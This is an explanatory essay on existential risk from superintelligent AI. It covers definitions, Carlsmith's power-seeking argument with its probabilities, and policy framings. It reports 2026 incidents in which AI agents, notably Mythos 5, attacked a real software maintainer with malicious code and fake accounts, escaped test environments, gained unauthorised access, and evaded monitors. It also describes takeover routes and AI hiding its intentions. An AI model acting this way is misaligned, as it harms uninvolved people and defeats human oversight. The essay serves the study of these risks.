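# Existential risk from superintelligent AI and whether it should shape regulation

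## What do people mean by existential risk from superintelligent AI?

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will cause human extinction, or will leave humanity alive but permanently unable to shape its own future. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have written about it since the middle of the twentieth century. Governments took up the issue in 2023, and people have since argued over how likely it is and whether laws should address it specifically. They disagree partly about the facts of AI and partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

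### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or severely and permanently limit what that life could become. Permanence is central to this definition. Bostrom wrote that a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade would be horrible, but he classed both as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

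The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), on his book of the same name. By potential he means the value of the best futures that people could realistically bring about. Extinction would destroy it, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or a dystopia with no way out. Ord does not treat every replacement of humans as a loss. If people created digital successors, he would count them as heirs if they could realise one of those good futures, but not if their existence had very little value. The definition therefore depends on a judgement about what is worth having, so two people who agree on a forecast can still disagree about whether it describes a catastrophe.

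Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would narrow the term to mean mainly extinction, since that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day in any case, if only with the heat death of the universe, so what is catastrophic is dying out early. The definition can easily be changed to specify early extinction. A bigger problem, at least for AI, is that the narrow definition leaves out one of the outcomes that worry people most, in which people survive under machines they cannot overrule.

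Catastrophic risk is a wider category, the risk of very large harm that need not be permanent. Ord mentions one threshold for a global catastrophe, a single disaster that kills a tenth of all people alive. The Black Death may have reached that threshold. It killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, but European civilisation did not collapse. Laws that use the term "catastrophic risk" set far lower thresholds, based on the number of deaths or the amount of monetary damage.

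Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific work, planning and persuasion. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether a disaster would require superintelligence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature and found that some authors explicitly tie the danger to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a "sufficiently capable machine" would be enough.

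Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describe it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a looser test. Its wording, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the loss to last. A US Senate bill of September 2025, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is looser still. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios begins with a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which,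 read literally, includes many ordinary software faults.

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Only strict loss of control is an existential catastrophe, though people use the same name for all three in public debate.

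Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate also use the terms for risk loosely. Among critics, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and the researcher Joy Buolamwini moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. Among those who take the danger seriously, an article by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and an overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues never separates catastrophic from existential risk. As a result, a critic who calls existential risk remote and a scientist who calls catastrophic risk near may each think the other is wrong, even though both may be right.

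### Three routes to disaster

In misuse, the AI follows instructions and the danger comes from the person giving them. For example, an AI model could explain the research on a deadly virus to a small group with little training in biology and help them plan a version that spreads more easily, which they then release. Swoboda and colleagues cite a precedent from chemistry. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Misuse does not require superintelligence. It also looks like the route on which a catastrophe is least likely to become existential, because the pathogen would have to kill nearly everyone or cause civilisation to collapse permanently.

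People could lose control to a misaligned system, one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, without ill will from anybody. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's from 2003, in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off, which would stop it making paperclips, and it uses the material in their bodies to make more. The example is deliberately silly, and isolates the claim that a harmless-sounding goal could be fatal if the system pursuing it were capable enough. It doesn't address whether anyone would build such a system or fail to stop it.

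The third route is the gradual erosion of human power, without any revolt. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve its loans because the system does it better, and its competitors follow. Ministries hand over the drafting of budgets, then of laws. Newspapers and courts also hand over their work. Forty years later, people still hold the offices, but none of them understands the decisions well enough to reverse one, and anyone who tried would lose out to rivals who kept relying on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of change, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, as a form of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive", and their chapter on loss of control deals only with the "active" kind, in which a system undermines human control. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment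 out of their grading because it is so uncertain. It is hard to place on any scale because it happens at no particular date, and possibly none of its victims would say that it had happened.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) makes the same distinction, between loss of control *to* AI and loss of control *of* AI. It compares the gradual route to the Soviet Union, where citizens slowly gave up property and free speech to a party that many of them had supported, and the resulting system came to exist chiefly to preserve itself. The comparison makes the gradual route easier to imagine, but it is imperfect because the Soviet Union ended, whereas an existential catastrophe is by definition permanent.

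### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. The paperclip story is of this type, and Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a single decisive moment. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions build up and wear away society's ability to recover, until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

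Her own scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public argument close to impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals break in through household devices. Society survives all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe anything they are told cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and it is built from the problems that critics of existential-risk talk usually ask governments to deal with first. Misuse is one of them, but the scenario also differs from the erosion of human power described above, because society stops functioning instead of carrying on without people in charge.

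Kasirzadeh considers the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, and a risk is existential only if the harm would be permanent. Her case that smaller harms can add up to a global catastrophe is stronger than her case that they can add up to an existential one, and she allows for the weaker reading. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that philosophers who model humanity's chances of surviving AI have considered too few ways things could go wrong.

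### From Good to the Statement on AI Risk

Fear of machine rule is older than computers. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines ruling over people in 1863, and in the early 1950s Alan Turing expected that machines would eventually take control. The modern form of the argument began in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

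For decades hardly anyone followed this up. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing about it informally, and Bostrom later treated it systematically, chiefly in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. The book made the subject respectable among some scientists and technology executives, though it remained a minority interest.

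That changed in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI had signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists in the world. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed.

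Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and said his government was looking at it very carefully. The White House press secretary said that AI's risks had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities, but did not use the word extinction. Some critics suspected a publicity exercise, or an attempt by large companies to get rules that suited them. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected that the warnings came from people who had poured billions into the companies concerned. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

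Swoboda and colleagues rightly point out that many signatories were academics, politicians and philanthropists with no such interest, so suspicion of the executives is not a reason to dismiss the academics' concern. But the sentence is easy to sign because it gives no probability, does not mention superintelligence or how extinction would happen, and proposes no law. In October 2025, campaigners put a more specific demand to the public, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

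### Framing and the main camps

The same rule can be justified in several ways, and the justification chosen, or framing, affects what the rule covers. For example, a rule might require developers to test AI models for safety. If the aim is to prevent extinction, the rule would naturally apply to the few most capable models, and the tests would look for deception, evasion of oversight and the ability to self-copy. Testing should also happen before the developer uses the model in-house, because a system could escape control before anyone sells it. If the aim is national security, the tests would focus on help with weapons and cyberattacks, and some of the results would probably be secret. If the aim is consumer protection, the rule would cover a cheap chatbot that gives bad medical advice or treats customers unequally, but it might not cover an unreleased model at all, because the model has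 no consumers yet.

The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of this effect. Its 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects by narrowing the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explain, sensibly enough, that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. But a legislator who used only the 2026 edition would have a shorter list of things to regulate.

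Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at a security think tank, explicitly frame the risk as a national-security issue. They argue that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a priority for national, human and economic security. Kasirzadeh shows that how the disaster is expected to unfold also affects which regulation is suitable. In her view, decisive risk calls for central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risk calls for many sector regulators who share information, much as financial supervisors watch for strain across the banking system. She would combine the two approaches.

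The main camps differ over both the danger and the remedy:

- Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think superintelligence would probably be fatal and want nobody to build it.
- Others who take the risk seriously, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, want safeguards and international oversight while development continues.
- Sceptics such as Gebru and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regard the danger as speculative and want attention on present harms, a position that *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, in the magazine Noema, shares when it calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario".
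- Kasirzadeh rejects the choice between present harms and existential risk, because on her account the first can grow into the second.
- A further group, strong in industry and in national governments, worries most about losing an AI race, and holds that strict rules at home would hand the lead to a rival country.

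## Why might a superintelligent AI escape human control, and what evidence is there?

People who expect a superintelligence to escape human control rarely suppose that it would hate anyone. They argue that a few developments, none of them outlandish on its own, would add up to a disaster. Bostrom gave the argument its classic form in *Superintelligence*. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, later split it into six premises and put a probability on each. With some of those premises merged, the argument runs as follows:

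1. People will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what their developers intend.
3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more of it with more resources, and if nobody switches it off. A misaligned system would therefore have reason to gain power and resist shutdown.
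4. A system far more capable than people could succeed at this even if they tried to stop it.
5. People would never regain control, and humanity's future would lose most of its value.

Bostrom assumes more than Carlsmith. His argument is about full superintelligence, which may arrive quickly through the kind of self-improvement that Good described. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI beat the best humans at some tasks that matter for power, and it allows for slow progress and many competing systems. Showing that a sudden intelligence explosion is unlikely would therefore weaken Bostrom's argument much more than Carlsmith's.

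### Will anyone build such a system?

It would be surprising if the human brain were the upper limit of intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through about two billion cycles. Signals travel along nerves at a few hundred metres a second, and light in a cable is roughly a million times faster. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These comparisons, which Carlsmith takes from Bostrom, don't show that machines can plan more wisely than people, but they make it hard to argue that human intelligence is the maximum possible.

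The Noema essay objects that superintelligence may not be a coherent idea, because there are many forms of intelligence and no single scale on which to rank them. This is a fair complaint about loose talk of IQ. But Carlsmith remarks that houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion is still better to live in than a shack. His argument needs AI to be better than people at skills such as planning, learning and persuading, which doesn't require a single scale.

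Carlsmith's own main doubt is whether anyone will need AI that plans. A collection of narrow tools, each doing one job and with no strategy of its own, might do everything that customers want. In 2021 he gave his second premise a probability of 80 per cent, and this possibility accounted for most of the remaining 20. A world of narrow tools is still possible, but developers have since moved away from it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, observed in October 2026 that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

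### Would its goals be the wrong ones?

Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour in pursuit of something the AI's developers did not want. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. An AI that loses money on the stock market because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its developers wanted.

Training could give an AI goals its developers did not intend in two ways. First, developers cannot reward exactly what they want, so they reward something correlated with it, and a capable system may find a way to get the reward without doing what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another AI, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to position its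 hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Second, even with a perfect reward, training selects systems that perform well but does not determine why they do. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing. It would certainly understand these values. Carlsmith agrees that it would understand them, and expects that developers will need AI to understand human concepts to make it useful at all. But a system can know what people want without wanting it, much as a fraudster can know very well what the victim would prefer.

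A better objection is that developers do not need perfection. Carlsmith distinguishes a fully aligned system, which would behave well in any physically possible situation, from a practically aligned one, which behaves well in the situations it actually meets and is much easier to achieve. Developers can train against any power-seeking they observe, limit what the system can do, and monitor it. He thinks this might help a great deal, and gives only 40 per cent, one of the two lowest figures in his argument, to the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. The reply is that developers can only train against behaviour they can see, and a system may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

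### Why would a machine want power?

Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed several things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming more capable, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Even a very simple system can show something like it. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps, rewarding the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

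Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks the idea that AI would seek power confuses machines with animals. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans seek power because natural selection favoured creatures that fought to survive and dominate, and that nobody has to build AI that way. They have a point, since much popular writing does seem to assume that intelligence comes with ambition. But as Carlsmith points out, the argument that AI might seek power rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. Even a system with no fear of death would have a reason to avoid being unplugged if its goal were to fetch coffee, because it couldn't do that once it was switched off.

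The fact that most people don't seek great wealth or power is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it looks. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company because the effort is great and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. On Carlsmith's account, people are restrained partly by ethics and partly by the fact that others are about as strong as they are, and an AI would not automatically have either restraint.

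A stronger form of LeCun's objection is that AI developers can try to produce humble systems, while evolution was not trying to produce humble creatures. If a system that runs an electricity grid wrongly sent power only to town A, it could plan this cleverly and still never consider hacking into other computers to do it better, because its training might have taught it to pass over such plans. Carlsmith admits that this is possible and calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. Some writers, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and Alexander Turner and colleagues, have tried to establish a general tendency to seek power mathematically. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges to such results. If he is right, no theorem will settle the matter, and the evidence has to come from what trained systems do.

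### What did AI agents do in 2026?

On 28 July 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's test systems. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents using several models, asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten involved its Mythos 5 model, which had 43 runs in all. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

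Nobody was harmed, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The conditions were also unusual, because testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber behaviour. AISI stresses that the public does not get this combination.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as simulated characters, so it might have sincerely believed they were not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident at AISI with a simulator in place of the internet. The model resumes long tasks from a summary of its earlier work, and they added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

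With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. When it resumed the task it attacked anyway, in all 25 trials with the full 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 trials. Those three attacks are concerning, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but a direct order mostly worked where 16 relevant facts had not. The failure was therefore less about disobedience than about how the model handled facts that stood in the way of its task.

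Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was a bot. It also sometimes argued that the environment was artificial because the date was 2026, although the model itself came into use in June 2026. Several less capable models made fewer such errors, so a lack of ability presumably doesn't fully explain them. The researchers hypothesise that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process.

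To test whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, between two and five times each for the main results. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
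|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
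| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties, so its zero is weak evidence of how a more capable version would behave. The low rates of Anthropic's newer models may be good news, but those models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the models had improved or had become better at spotting a test. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89 per cent of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. The study covers only cybersecurity challenges and relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasons.

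OpenAI had a similar problem to AISI's. On 21 July it disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, DH Insights reported. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In those cases a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, so they did not escape in the same sense. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the testers were partly to blame for the mistake.

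None of these agents appears to have had survival or power over people as a goal. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, which fits the third premise rather well. The model didn't need a drive to dominate to invent false identities and pressure a stranger, because doing so was useful for solving a puzzle. But cheating to solve a puzzle is far from planning to disempower humanity, and the July test was not about shutdown. The incidents therefore support the claims about goals and means, but leave open whether such behaviour could succeed on a large scale.

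### Could people stop it?

Humans could probably keep control of the AI models of 2026, because the models were not capable enough to prevent it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

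The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists limitations, including the possibility that dangerous capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

If weakness is the main safeguard, it matters how long that weakness will last. METR had much better access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most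 informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A doubling of speed on well-specified tasks is far short of Good's intelligence explosion. But it does mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first step in Good's account, and that people have less time to find a better safeguard than AI's limited abilities.

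Some sceptics think that capability of this kind would never be enough. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, stresses the social and physical limits on what any AI could do. Carlsmith takes such limits seriously. A chip factory costs billions of dollars. Science needs laboratories and experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is, and large projects are hard to hide. Beating the best individual human is also much easier than beating all of humanity's organisations, equipped with AI of their own. He concludes that getting from seeking power to having it is far from trivial, and estimates a 40 per cent chance that misaligned systems would disempower nearly everyone if they had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

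But an AI does not need a body if it can get people to act for it. It could pay, persuade or deceive them. Mythos 5 tried to deceive the software maintainer in July, but failed. Nobody can yet test whether a much more persuasive system would succeed against people who were on their guard.

The Noema essay makes a more specific version of the physical objection. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, which it would need as we need plants. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated, and robotics is progressing much more slowly than software. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would kill everyone soon after it was built. It is a weaker reason to expect it to stay under control, since it could depend on people without obeying them, as farmers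 depend on their cattle. The protection would also last only until machines could do the work, and many companies are trying to build machines that can.

Full automation would take a long time, though, and the same authors argue that people could intervene at each major step. Swoboda and colleagues set this argument out formally. Before a superintelligence could cause disaster, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. According to the argument, people can prevent the disaster because they could choose differently at each of these checkpoints. Steven Pinker's simpler version is that people should not build a dangerous superintelligence in the first place. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, once asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn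 the computers off, though he has since called AI an existential risk, chiefly because of misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would hold once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It might also build itself so deeply into power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage. Their argument relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that outperforms people at every cognitive task would not necessarily succeed at any particular theft or takeover, because some of these may be impossible for anyone. Still, it would be imprudent to plan as if all of them were impossible.

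They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, more promising. It would work only if people recognised a dangerous system in advance and cooperated to prevent anyone from building it, and neither is assured. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2023 letter.

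People can intervene only if they notice that an AI is escaping their control, and the events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether they would. AISI noticed quickly. Anthropic found its first three incidents only after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and that search missed a fourth, which happened in January and came to light in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and says it found nothing else as serious. Models also tend to justify their actions, which can make problems harder to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's cases, the company's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

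### Are people the real problem?

The same incidents could be seen as mostly human error. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta had connected models to the internet by accident and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. On this view, the danger comes from people who are careless, greedy or too impressed by AI, and the remedy is better conduct.

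In the argument from human frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, AI can pose an existential risk only where human failings allow it to. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are plenty of other reasons to reduce them. On this view, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

The conclusion does not follow, because even if human failings are always involved, it may take a good deal of research on takeover scenarios to discover which failings matter. Someone who had never imagined an agent attacking a stranger to solve a puzzle would have had less reason to monitor for it. Swoboda and colleagues also raise a problem with the first step. Suppose several research teams each do something sensible, but the combination is dangerous. A defender of the argument can say that failing to foresee this was also a human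 failing. But then every accident with any technology is due to human failings, and the claim is no longer useful for deciding what to do about AI. Finally, some failings may be impossible to fix. For example, people cannot read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they have to ask an AI to do it.

Martin's criticism of the tests is nevertheless correct, and AISI has since tightened its security and monitoring. Better monitoring would have stopped the agents sooner, but it would not explain why, in the replays, Mythos 5 attacked someone it described, when asked, as a real person. The agents' behavior needed attention as well as the security of the tests.

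### Would the loss be permanent?

People have recovered from many technological disasters, so it is natural to expect that they would recover from losing control of an AI. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously. He expects failures of growing severity before any final one, and thinks people might well contain them. A frightening enough accident can change what governments are willing to do. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power. People have also largely refrained from human cloning, although they could have pursued it.

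On his account, AI differs from other disasters because it could resist the clean-up. Nuclear contamination is hard to remove, but it isn't trying to spread. A misaligned AI with long-term aims might behave well for years because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk, and people would see nothing to correct until it was too late. Competition could also weaken the response, since careful developers fall behind careless ones if safer systems cost more or do less. These considerations make recovery uncertain but not impossible, and much depends on whether AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from smaller failures.

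Carlsmith gives 95 per cent to his last premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject this premise, on the grounds that any sufficiently intelligent being might come to see what is truly valuable and run the world better than people do. Carlsmith is unconvinced, because making a computer cleverer will not lead it to see that it ought to win at chess if it has been programmed to lose. He does think that sharing power with AI might one day be right, especially if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, but he objects to a transfer of power that nobody chose.

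### Why do the probabilities differ so much?

Carlsmith multiplied his figures together to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic, planning AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
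| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He described the result as unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, it ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first two rows concern whether people will build such AI. Anyone who now regards both as certain and leaves the other rows unchanged gets about 10 per cent.

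Others have applied their own probabilities to the same argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3 per cent, then about 4 after reconsidering one premise. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, got more than 77. Part of this gap arises because the argument multiplies the probabilities of its premises, which compounds the differences at each step. Someone who gives each of six premises a probability of 50 per cent gets a result under 2 per cent, while someone who gives each of them 90 gets 53. The second person is perhaps not wildly more confident about each premise, but their final answer is more than thirty times as high.

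The rest of the gap concerns what would happen by default. Several reviewers objected that a chain of six premises makes catastrophe look as if it requires six things to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this biases estimates downwards, because Carlsmith asks how people might avoid a catastrophe when he should ask how they would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Soares likewise thinks there are many ways to fail, and expects governments and companies to respond so badly to warnings that even a fairly easy technical problem could defeat them. Estimates could also be biased upwards. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

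Surveys can reach beyond a small circle of friends, but their results can depend on how questions are worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers evidently had no settled figure in mind, and the wording influenced their answers. Experts in building AI are also not necessarily experts in forecasting what societies will do with it. The results show that many people in the field take the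 danger seriously, but whether the estimates are firm enough to guide law is a separate question.

Optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI seem to disagree more about causes and forecasts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises, and human reviewers checked a sample of 200. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The paper then paired opposing arguments and identified the underlying points on which they conflicted. On average, about 40 per cent of these points concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values.

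The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people may not state their real values. But the pattern is plausible, and LeCun's dispute with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is an example. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones, as spam filters do from junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software could never have a serious fault and people would get no second chance after a failure. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

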